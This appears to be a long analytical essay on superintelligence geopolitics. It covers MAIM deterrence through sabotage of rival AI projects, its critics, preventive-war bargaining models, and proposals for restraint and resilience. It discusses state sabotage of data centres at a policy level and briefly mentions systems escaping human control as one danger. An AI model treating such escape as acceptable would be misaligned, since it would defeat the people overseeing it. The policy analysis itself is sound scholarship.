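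Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang don't expect MAIM to stay stable by itself. They want governments to tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they might respond. They also want companies to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They think states should learn to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, and should eventually accept inspections.

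*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation means keeping advanced chips, stolen models and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Competitiveness includes making more AI chips in the United States. Nonproliferation conflicts with deterrence, because it needs secure laboratories while MAIM needs laboratories that a rival state can penetrate. The paper proposes defences that can stop terrorists but not a superpower. This standard is hard to maintain, because a company whose models are stolen by a foreign intelligence service can't control where the copies go next.

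In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the MAIM paper left unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A reader who defended the paper in the comments on their article agreed that it could have been clearer, and suggested separating the factual claim that AI projects are vulnerable today from the recommendation that states keep them vulnerable as the technology changes. The prediction could be correct even if the recommendation is unwise.

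### How MAIM differs from MAD

Under MAIM, a state threatens to prevent a rival from acquiring a capability that does not yet exist, whereas under MAD it threatens to retaliate after an attack. Most of the other differences between the two follow from this.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act | Launching a nuclear attack | Making a bid for superintelligence |
| When the threatened response comes | After the attack | Before the bid succeeds |
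| What each side must be able to see | Missiles in flight, or their effects | Progress inside a research project |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| What must stay usable | Enough weapons to retaliate | The means of sabotage |
| How the threat deters | Punishment | Mainly denial |
| Effect required | Damage that a few warheads can do | A delay long enough to matter |
| Danger of waiting | Small, if forces can survive | Possibly total |

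The last row matters most in a crisis. A state with missile submarines can wait out an alarm because its threat will be just as strong tomorrow. Under MAIM, a state that waits too long may face a rival whose new superintelligence can block any sabotage. The state that waits is more like the American bombers that worried Wohlstetter, which were useful only if they acted before the enemy did.

Schelling's threshold rule shows how MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state loses 100 if its rival's bid succeeds and 20 if it sabotages the project, counting the likely reprisals. It should act once it thinks the bid has more than a 20 percent chance of success. If the rival promises harsher reprisals, raising the state's loss from sabotage to 60, the threshold rises to 60 percent. False alarms are then less likely to cause an attack, but the threat of sabotage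 is also less believable, because the state will tolerate a much higher risk before it acts. Putting nuclear missiles in submarines both calmed crises and strengthened deterrence, but MAIM has no obvious equivalent.

Under MAIM, hardened data centres are the equivalent of missile defences. In 1972 the superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences, partly because a state whose cities were safe might feel free to attack. Similarly, a state whose data centres were safe from sabotage might feel free to pursue superintelligence, so the proposal discourages hardening.

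Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* says that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of the contrast. They call the comparison with MAD pedagogical, and compare MAIM instead with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAIM needs to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can better verify, whereas MAD has helped to prevent nuclear war for decades.

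This answers some objections. Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make MAD work and found none of them clearly present in MAIM. One was that the victim of a nuclear attack knows whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't depend on attribution. They are right about deterrence by denial, since sabotage can ruin a training run even if the victim never learns who did it. But attribution still affects what happens next. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments may find it harder to distinguish technical malfunction from deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque. If two governments had each threatened to sabotage the other's projects, an ordinary failure in a data centre would look suspicious.

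### Could a state see a bid coming?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, examines what states would have to observe for deterrence to work. It appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold points out that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch but may be poor guides to progress, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data can matter as much. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than its American competitors, senior officials from two American administrations said it had surprised them.

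Progress may also be too fast to follow, and may happen in many laboratories at once. Spying can also provoke a rival, because an agent who learns how close a laboratory is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. Arnold thought China could monitor its rival more easily, given American companies' weak security and the greater freedom of Chinese counterintelligence. In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Such theft gives Beijing the visibility that MAIM requires, but also helps it catch up.

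A state watching its rival could raise a false alarm or miss a real bid for superintelligence. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service and mistaking this for such a bid. It might also miss a powerful new model design. If real bids are rare, false alarms could easily be the more common error. Suppose analysts assess 1,000 situations, 20 of which are real bids. If they catch 90 percent of the real bids and wrongly flag 10 percent of the rest, they will raise 116 alarms, 98 of them false. Better intelligence would help, but each side would have a strong reason to hide its work from a rival that had threatened to attack it.

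Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, because governments that can't see what their rivals are doing may panic. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. But Arnold's main claim was that MAIM can't work without better observation, and Hendrycks and Khoja largely concede this. They point to early research on verifying where chips are and on inspecting data centres with the help of AI. If those methods work, they might show how much computing a rival does long before they can reveal its discoveries.

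### Where would the line be?

In MIRI's essay, David Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions drawn from deterrence theory. The opponent must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing a red line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor and communicate that line. The deterrer must have the means and the will to respond. The threatened losses must outweigh the gains, and the opponent must take both into account when deciding.

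He thinks the red line is the weakest part. A ban on fully automated research would apply very late, when the necessary systems already exist and superintelligence may follow quickly. An earlier line is hard to draw because AI abilities tend to improve together. A developer who trains a better programming assistant also gets a better AI researcher, and may be unable to predict how much better. Further training and new software tools can then extend a finished model's abilities. A rival could therefore approach fully automated research in small steps, none of which seemed serious enough to risk a crisis over. George and Smoke found that challengers got around deterrence in the nuclear age in much the same way.

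METR found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but that people still direct it, so the line is already blurred. A government could describe the company either as using a productivity tool or as being most of the way to a recursion.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Courts apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them in advance. If talks fail to make a limit clear, a small act of sabotage can do so. Delaney later added that NATO countries deter Russian aircraft without publishing exactly what a pilot must do to be shot down.

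These examples answer the demand for precision. They are less helpful on monitoring, because an air force can see an intruding aircraft and a government knows when its power grid has failed. Ambiguity about the response to a visible act is much easier to tolerate than ambiguity about whether the act has happened. On speed, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If so, a state that noticed the recursion had begun would have time to act.

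Abecassis also found the argument circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. But a state can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't detect, and without inspections it may be unable to detect a recursion. It could instead threaten other targets, such as ordinary AI services or assets unrelated to AI, until its rival let inspectors in, but Abecassis doubts that states would submit to such blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as an "organic" route to transparency, but they don't explain how a state would begin. Espionage might provide enough information to start, if laboratories stay as easy to penetrate as they were in 2025.

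Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other governments can watch factories and buildings more easily than research. But such a line would also hold back many useful applications of AI, and states would have to threaten force over activities they now regard as ordinary business.

### Would sabotage buy enough time?

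A nuclear threat can deter even if most of the warheads would fail to arrive, but a threat of sabotage depends on being able to stop or seriously delay a project. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would do so, because a determined state could rebuild a data centre, move training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or eventually put it underground. MIRI's essay adds that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

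*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary that RAND published within days of the original paper, raises a deeper objection. It argues that stopping one's own programme "would entail essentially the same costs" as having a rival sabotage it (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja). A state that tries and fails ends up roughly where it would have been if it had never tried. It loses the money it spent, but that may be little compared with what it stood to gain.

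Suppose a state values superintelligence at 100 and the attempt takes resources worth 5. Sabotage that only stops the project deters the state only if its chance of success is above 95 percent. If successful sabotage also causes the state other losses worth 50, the figure falls to about 63 percent. Abecassis likewise concludes that unless sabotage is nearly certain to work, MAIM has to rely on broader punishment, which is more likely to lead to war. If leaders value superintelligence at only 10 because they think it is likely to escape control, a 50 percent chance of successful sabotage is enough, even without the other losses. MAIM would therefore work best on governments that already doubt the value of superintelligence.

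Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a bid. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection that could have gone to research. It may also prefer slower methods that alarm its rivals less. And if it hardens its project and refuses to talk, others will learn what it intends and can consider "sober next steps". These benefits are plausible, but they fall short of deterring a bid altogether. The phrase "sober next steps" also leaves the hardest decision unexplained, because the next step against a well-protected project would presumably be more violent.

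Delay could be more useful than the critics allow. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in April 2025. If the danger of a recursion comes from a lead of that size, six months of disruption might remove the danger without destroying anything permanently. The reader who defended the paper in the comments on their article suggested counting the theft of a model as sabotage because it also narrows the gap. But the trailing state would have to keep interfering for as long as its rival kept trying. Abecassis reports that in wargames he had seen, the two sides covertly sabotaged each other and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

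Much therefore depends on how long AI projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that protecting them would take a lot of time and effort and put a company behind its competitors. That may hold for a commercial race, but a government that thought its survival was at stake would probably protect its projects anyway. *Against racing to AGI* raises many of the same concerns about a race as MAIM, but it argues that if projects were protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain and the regime would become dangerously unstable.

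### Would a state dare to carry out the threat?

A saboteur has to consider how the victim might retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. It supports their point, but it also counts against MAIM, because it might deter an attack on a large American data centre.

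Physical attacks would be riskier still. Mazarr recalls that he and his two RAND colleagues doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking only of the enormous sites that train the leading models, and in 2025 there were few of those. The success of an attack would depend on how many other sites could take over the work, and that number will grow if companies keep building.

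Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (December 2025) added that the United States seemingly could not tell a conventional strike by China's longest-range missiles from a nuclear one. American commanders would have to decide, before the missiles landed, whether they were nuclear. A threat meant to prevent a future danger might then cause the kind of panic that Schelling described.

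Hendrycks and Khoja reply to worries about escalation by saying that a bid for dominance is itself the aggression. Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", which Hendrycks and Khoja think mistakes self-defence for attack. They expect norms to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Norms may well change, but a state may retaliate even if the attack on it was justified, and the reply deals mainly with justification. The comparison with Iran has the same weakness, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

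States also differ in how much they have to lose from a contest in sabotage. Russia, with a large nuclear arsenal and a weak AI industry, has much less to lose than a state with valuable AI projects. Delaney thinks Russia may therefore have more reason than China to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models.

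### What would China have to believe?

MAIM also requires a government to be convinced that it is in danger. Delaney restates the argument as three claims about a case in which the United States leads. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would cease to be a great power. The second is that China would then attack American AI projects effectively enough to delay them by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

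Whether China expects to be disempowered depends on how fast AI improves. If progress is slow, China may never face a large American lead. If it is very fast, China may not notice in time. Delaney thinks an intermediate transition, lasting months to years, would give China both a reason and an opportunity to act. But he notes that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies can report what a laboratory has built much more reliably than they can predict how it will affect the balance of power.

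Hendrycks and Khoja answered an earlier version of this doubt by arguing that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little reason to spy on rival AI projects or prepare to disrupt them, since that is their job even when the stakes are low. They also assume that Chinese analysts are as alert as American ones. This makes preparation likely, but an order to attack would have to come from political leaders who accepted the whole chain of reasoning. Mazarr finds that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition with no approaching moment of strategic defeat. CNAS likewise finds that AGI is not Beijing's "North Star".

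Delaney gives the three claims probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, which multiply to about a 25 percent chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. Delaney presents these figures as personal judgments, and Rapoport's complaint about numbers that measure only somebody's feelings applies to them. Delaney also counts the claim about Chinese attacks as true only if attacks cause the delay, so the estimate leaves out cases in which the threat alone persuades the United States to hold back, which is when deterrence works best. The estimate is better read as the chance of a confrontation that ends in American restraint.

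### Later versions and official responses

The September 2025 proposal is more modest than the original. It relies less on the comparison with MAD, accepts vague limits and allows states to develop inspections over time. It also counts partial results, such as pushing a rival towards less risky research, as success. These changes make MAIM easier to defend but make it harder to say what would count as failure. A later variant, Multi-Sovereign MAIM, would combine deterrence with an international organisation that controls computing resources.

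Among the RAND critics, Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI and protect themselves against others who might. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make the American AI industry more resilient. Both plans would remove the vulnerability that MAIM relies on to keep the peace.

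Advocates have taken MAIM to policymakers. The CAIS Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* called it "not a theoretical exercise" and urged them to implement the strategy. In September 2026 a former national security adviser from the Obama years published a report urging the United States to begin drills for responding to China's AI development. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the report as a call to consider attacking Chinese data centres. Although the recommendation was unofficial, a Chinese planner judging whether American threats were credible would have reason to read it.

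Chinese officials have commented on attacks carried out with AI, a subject close to MAIM, which concerns attacks on AI. In March 2026 a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry about reports that the Pentagon and leading companies were discussing AI tools that could search China's power grids for weaknesses. The ministry replied that the United States was the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). *We’re all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote that September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure. In practice, attacks with AI and attacks on AI may be hard to tell apart, because a data centre needs electricity and an intruder in the power grid could be preparing for either kind of attack.

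An attack on a data centre may also have nothing to do with superintelligence. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that such sites may increasingly attract adversaries who simply want to harm a rival. The victim would then have to guess whether the attack was a warning about a red line or the start of a wider conflict.

Pressure to protect American laboratories is also growing. In November 2026, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national responsibility. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see hardening AI projects against sabotage as a drastic escalation, even though most governments would consider such protection ordinary prudence. A government that followed both pieces of advice would have to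 decide how effective to make its own defences.

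## Why might a state attack a rival's AI programme, and what could avert it?

How strong those defences need to be depends on why a rival would attack. Scholars of international relations have a general theory of attacks on states that have done no harm yet, which starts by asking why the two sides didn't make a deal instead. War destroys lives and wealth, so both could do better by agreeing beforehand on the division the war would have produced. In 1995 James Fearon, who later wrote about AGI and secure nuclear forces, examined why states sometimes fail to agree. One reason is that each side knows more about its own strength than its rival does, and may gain by exaggerating it. Another is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal it will later want to break.

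In 2006 Robert Powell argued that this commitment problem explains wars that had seemed to have quite different causes. In each case, power was about to shift quickly and by a large amount. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's work as the standard example of how such a shift can turn bargaining into war even if both sides know everything about each other.

### A promise the rising state can't keep

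Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two states dispute something worth 1 today and another 4 over the years to come. One of them is building advanced AI. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all of it for good. If they fight later, the state without advanced AI has only a 10 percent chance. Whoever wins, a war leaves each side worse off by 0.15 for every 1 at stake.

Fighting now yields the declining state 0.5 minus 0.15, or 0.35, for each 1 at stake. The whole prize is worth 5, so war is worth 1.75. If the state keeps the peace, its rival can give it at most all of today's prize, which is worth 1. Later, war would cost the state more than it could expect to win, so its rival can safely ignore its demands and give it nothing. Peace is therefore worth at most 1, and the state attacks.

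Both states would prefer to share the prize equally for ever, which would give each 2.5. The rising state might sincerely offer this, but both states can foresee that once it is strong, it could take the other half without a fight. Small changes to the example make peace possible.

| Change to the example | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer | Can a deal prevent war? |
|---|---|---|---|
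| None | 1.75 | 1 | No |
| War costs 0.45, as it might under nuclear risk | 0.25 | 1 | Yes |
| The future counts only as much as the present | 0.70 | 1 | Yes |
| The later chance of winning is 35 percent | 1.75 | 1.80 | Yes |

The second row gives the main reason to doubt that the United States or China would attack the other. In this example, a deal becomes possible once the cost of war reaches 0.3, and a nuclear exchange would far exceed that. The third row represents a slower shift, in which more of what matters to the states comes before the balance of power changes. The last row shows that a state can accept a substantial decline if it keeps enough strength to bargain with.

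The example also makes war look better than it usually is, because in it one victory settles the dispute for good. Air strikes that only delayed a rival's AI programme by a year would gain much less, and the attacker would soon face the same choice again.

The case for an American race to superintelligence assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that these same assumptions, if true, give rivals a strong reason to stop the United States by force.

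### How likely is a preventive attack?

RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the fullest study of the question, and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

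Burdette and Demelash's framework has four variables: the kind of power shift that leaders expect, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes these variables from a revised version of the study. The worked example includes the first three but takes the fourth for granted by assuming that the rising state will use its strength. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect the changes to be rapid and the first state to build it to keep its lead.

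A plausible explanation for the finding about monopolies is that a state with a monopoly, though it has less to fear, would know that the technology worked and might expect to win with few losses, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a forecast. The nearest precedent is the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Some American officers and officials favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, called for one in public in August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, and the administration disowned his speech. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied how to attack China's nuclear sites before its first test, but President Johnson decided against it. Both cases support a low estimate, though American leaders did not expect the other side's bomb to give it control of the world in either case.

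Rendall and colleagues are also doubtful, partly because policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. This makes governments slower to attack over AI, but also slower to guard against AI that escapes control. A government also seems unlikely to start a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Even in the Cuban crisis, though, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strikes many of his advisers had wanted.

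A state that is behind may also have better options than attacking. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND suggests that China might let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, believing it would put the technology to better use. Destroying the laboratories would then be a mistake, because China would want to spy on them. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control and use an AGI built by a private company.

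A war that began for other reasons could still lead to attacks on AI facilities. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Mueller adds that in such a war either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or pressure its government.

Clark describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. If leaders are more likely to attack the more they believe in powerful AI, explaining the technology to them may raise the risk of an attack, but saying nothing would leave them unprepared. Clark does not think the right choice is obvious.

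### Is a slow approach to AGI more dangerous than a fast one?

The volume by Kreps and colleagues contains two opposite answers. In one, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI arrives when governments can't tell what their rivals have or what they would not tolerate. Her evidence is the period from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the superpowers contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a fast approach to AGI might be safer than a slow one, provided governments can watch each other's progress.

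Kreps also expects AGI itself to calm crises. She describes it as "cognitive infrastructure" that could trace the effects of sanctions or a blockade and show leaders how an opponent might interpret them. Governments and companies would build their own systems but could agree on common ways to test them and present the results. Kreps thinks rivals whose systems made roughly the same forecasts would be less likely to misread each other in a crisis, so she sees a benefit in the kind of uniformity that critics complain AI brings to writing and art.

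Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger. The Cold War balance became somewhat stable only after years of theory, diplomacy and contact between armed forces, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A state that believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike, even with incomplete information. Brundage calls this pre-emptive war, though the usual term is preventive war. He also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems respond to each other too quickly for people to intervene, much as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010.

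Kreps and Brundage worry about different parts of Fearon's explanation. The ambiguity that concerns Kreps is a problem of information. Rendall and colleagues support her, because a government may not know that a secret cyberattack has already compromised its forces. Two states might then go to war, each expecting to win. The sudden shift in power that concerns Brundage is closer to a commitment problem, which better information doesn't solve. In the worked example, both states know everything, and one attacks because of what it knows. A government that clearly saw it was losing might be more dangerous than one that was still unsure.

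Kreps's remedy therefore relies more on transparency than on speed. She assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. She also admits that a state may be worse off if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. The history she cites supports the emphasis on transparency, since satellites did much to reduce the superpowers' uncertainty about each other's missiles and would have done so however fast either side was building them.

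Kreps and Brundage also expected AI to advance at very different speeds. In 2025 Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. METR's measurements since then fit Brundage's timetable better. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short, but governments will have little time to develop the ways of monitoring each other that Kreps's argument requires.

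### Five ways to avert an attack

MAIM relies on the threat of an attack to deter rivals from seeking dominance. Other writers want to make attacks less tempting, and most borrow from the Cold War too. Mueller sorts the options into three approaches. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint backed by resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller set out a strategy they call AGI Rideout. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its rivals. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Coercive Cooperation* for pressing a rival into an arrangement that benefits both sides.

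| Proposal | Cold War model | Mechanism | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller's three approaches | Denial, punishment and inducements | Make an attack look futile, costly or worse than peace | Leaders avoid large risks when they decide on war |
| AGI Rideout | Forces that can absorb a first strike | Toughen the AI industry and counter a rival's new weapons | Countermeasures can keep up |
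| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Secure second-strike forces | Promise not to attack, and stay able to retaliate | Progress will be gradual and uneven |
| *Demonstrating Restraint* | Nuclear forces designed for stability | Make dominating others costly or impossible for the leader | Some penalty can outweigh the gains from dominance |
| Drexler's coercive cooperation | Schelling's warnings and Jervis's security dilemma | Press a rival to join in building defences that both can check | AI can make defence easier than attack |

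### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller's first approach, "protect and preempt", includes hiding AI facilities, hardening them, defending them and keeping spares. These measures work whatever the rival does, but a state has to pay for most of them in advance. An attacker can also look for the weakest of an AI industry's many targets, which include power lines, chip factories and individual researchers. Cheap attacks are especially hard to discourage. If a cyberattack costs 1 and has a 2 percent chance of preventing a loss of 100, it is worth trying unless the attacker fears reprisals. Mueller notes that the same logic can extend to striking the rival's means of attack first, which could start the war that the defences were meant to prevent.

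His second approach is to threaten retaliation. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large attack on American or Chinese data centres, but are less likely to deter a small or ambiguous one. Mueller doubts that a threat to respond in kind would be enough, because a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own AI programme to damage a better one. Retaliation also requires knowing who attacked, which may be hard after covert sabotage.

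The third approach is to reassure and reward the rival, so that peace looks better to it. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders attacked because they thought their position would otherwise become desperate. He thinks benefits should continue only while the rival behaves well, since a rival that already has its reward has less reason to keep its side of the bargain. Governments can't pursue all three approaches fully. A state that leaves its own data centres exposed to reassure its rival can't also protect them, and sharing technology may ease suspicion while making the rival stronger. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one approach without harming the others, such as better ways to identify attackers.

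Mueller expects deterrence to work about as well for AI as for other disputes, because leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. Japan's decision to fight the United States counts against this. Its leaders understood that their odds in a long war were poor, but they chose war because of how bad they expected peace to be. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do, though he concedes that a government has little influence on expectations of AGI compared with companies that need to impress investors.

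### Living with a rival's lead

"Riding out" a nuclear attack means absorbing it before responding, instead of launching on warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they change. The aim is to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

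This could reduce the temptation to attack. In the worked example, a state attacks now if it expects its chance of winning a later war to fall to 10 percent, but can accept a deal if it expects a 35 percent chance. It could therefore remain weaker than its rival, provided it kept up well enough to bargain. Whether it could keep up depends on how fast the rival's weapons improved. Countermeasures that take five years to build are of little use against a rival that invents a new kind of weapon every few months, though the rival would also need time to build its weapons.

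*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives another reason to think that losing the lead may not be permanent. Jackson expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued they were in other complex and tightly connected systems. A country that reaches advanced AI first may then lose much of the benefit to failures that spread through its infrastructure, and a slower country that handles accidents better could overtake it. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to attack a rival that was ahead. But Jackson considers futures between abundance and catastrophe, in which benefits build up over time. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage within months would find little reassurance in this argument.

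Mazarr thinks such a sudden advantage is unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge through "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, and to take years to produce many of its practical benefits. He worries more about a series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist's pathogen or a system that escapes human control, which attacking a rival's data centres would not remove.

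Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would gather more intelligence on AI abroad and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to cripple, while keeping many ways to retaliate. He considers this closer to the logic of MAD than MAIM is.

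The third row of the worked example supports Mazarr, because a slow shift makes a deal possible. Evidence on the speed of the shift is mixed, since METR's measurements point to rapid change and Naam's figures to slower adoption. Mazarr accepts that leaders might act rashly if they believed change would be sudden, and that a single clear threshold would change his analysis. His plan is also in tension with itself, because he wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing its own. If China did the same, neither side could learn much about the other's AI, and the uncertainty that worries Kreps would return.

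### Can a leader promise restraint?

The other way to deal with a commitment problem is to make the promise believable. Patell and Guest imagine that the United States gains AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other countries, which they call "trampling" them, and ask how it could convince those countries beforehand that it wouldn't. They argue that this reassurance would benefit the United States, since a preventive war would do it great harm even if it won. They note that during the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

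They discuss two obstacles. The "power shift problem" is that penalties that restrain a country today may not restrain it once it is far stronger. A trillion-dollar fine, for example, might seem trivial after AI had multiplied the size of the economy. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president once world domination is within reach. A rival could therefore still be afraid even if it believed everything an American government said about its present aims.

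One traditional answer is for a state to make its promise harmful to break, for instance by making it in public, so that breaking it would be embarrassing. In the worked example, suppose the rising state promises to share the prize equally for ever. If it later breaks the promise, it gains the other half of a future worth 4, so it keeps its word only if the penalty for breaking it is greater than 2. That is twice the value of everything in dispute today, and embarrassment is rarely so large a penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it.

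They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible to trample others. Their proposals for AI systems include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide a model's behaviour, and using hardware to keep AI from having certain capabilities. These measures would address both problems if they could not be undone. But a rival would need to know that the published specification was in use and that no second model existed without it, which is hard to establish because AI is difficult to inspect.

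Reassurance is easier if the rival is already uncertain. It may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain one, or that the United States would use one to trample it. Suppose that, in the original example, the state that is falling behind will keep at least 0.35 of the prize in future unless it is trampled. It then attacks only if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above about 46 percent. If it is 80 percent sure of each of the three steps, the combined chance is 51 percent and it attacks. If American reassurance makes it only 60 percent sure of the last step, that the United States would use its advantage to trample it, the combined chance is 38 percent and it holds back. A promise that the rival still doubts may therefore be enough to prevent an attack.

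Private companies complicate such promises. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. The analysts saw a private firm's abilities as an extension of American power. Rendall and colleagues mention that AI might in future help governments make binding commitments, but that help could come after states most needed it.

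### Making defence easier than attack

Drexler wants to change the situation that makes promises necessary. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he argues that advanced AI could design and build defensive systems on a huge scale, along with ways to verify that they were only defensive. Jervis's security dilemma eases when each side can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defence has the advantage. Drexler thinks AI could bring about both conditions. He thinks leaders ignore this possibility because they assume that superintelligent AI, though capable of almost anything else, could not make everyone safe.

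Drexler gives illustrative scores to the outcomes. If both states cooperate, each gets 95. If one dominates, it gets 100 and the loser gets −100. If both try to dominate, each faces an uncertain result between those extremes. Drexler believes that informed states that trust each other would cooperate, but on these figures a state that was sure of its rival's cooperation could still gain 5 by cheating. Even weak verification would remove that temptation. If a cheat who is caught ends up in a contest for dominance worth 0 on average, a 5 percent chance of being caught is enough to cancel the gain. Drexler admits that the small gap between 95 and 100 reflects material welfare and may leave out the pleasure of crushing an enemy.

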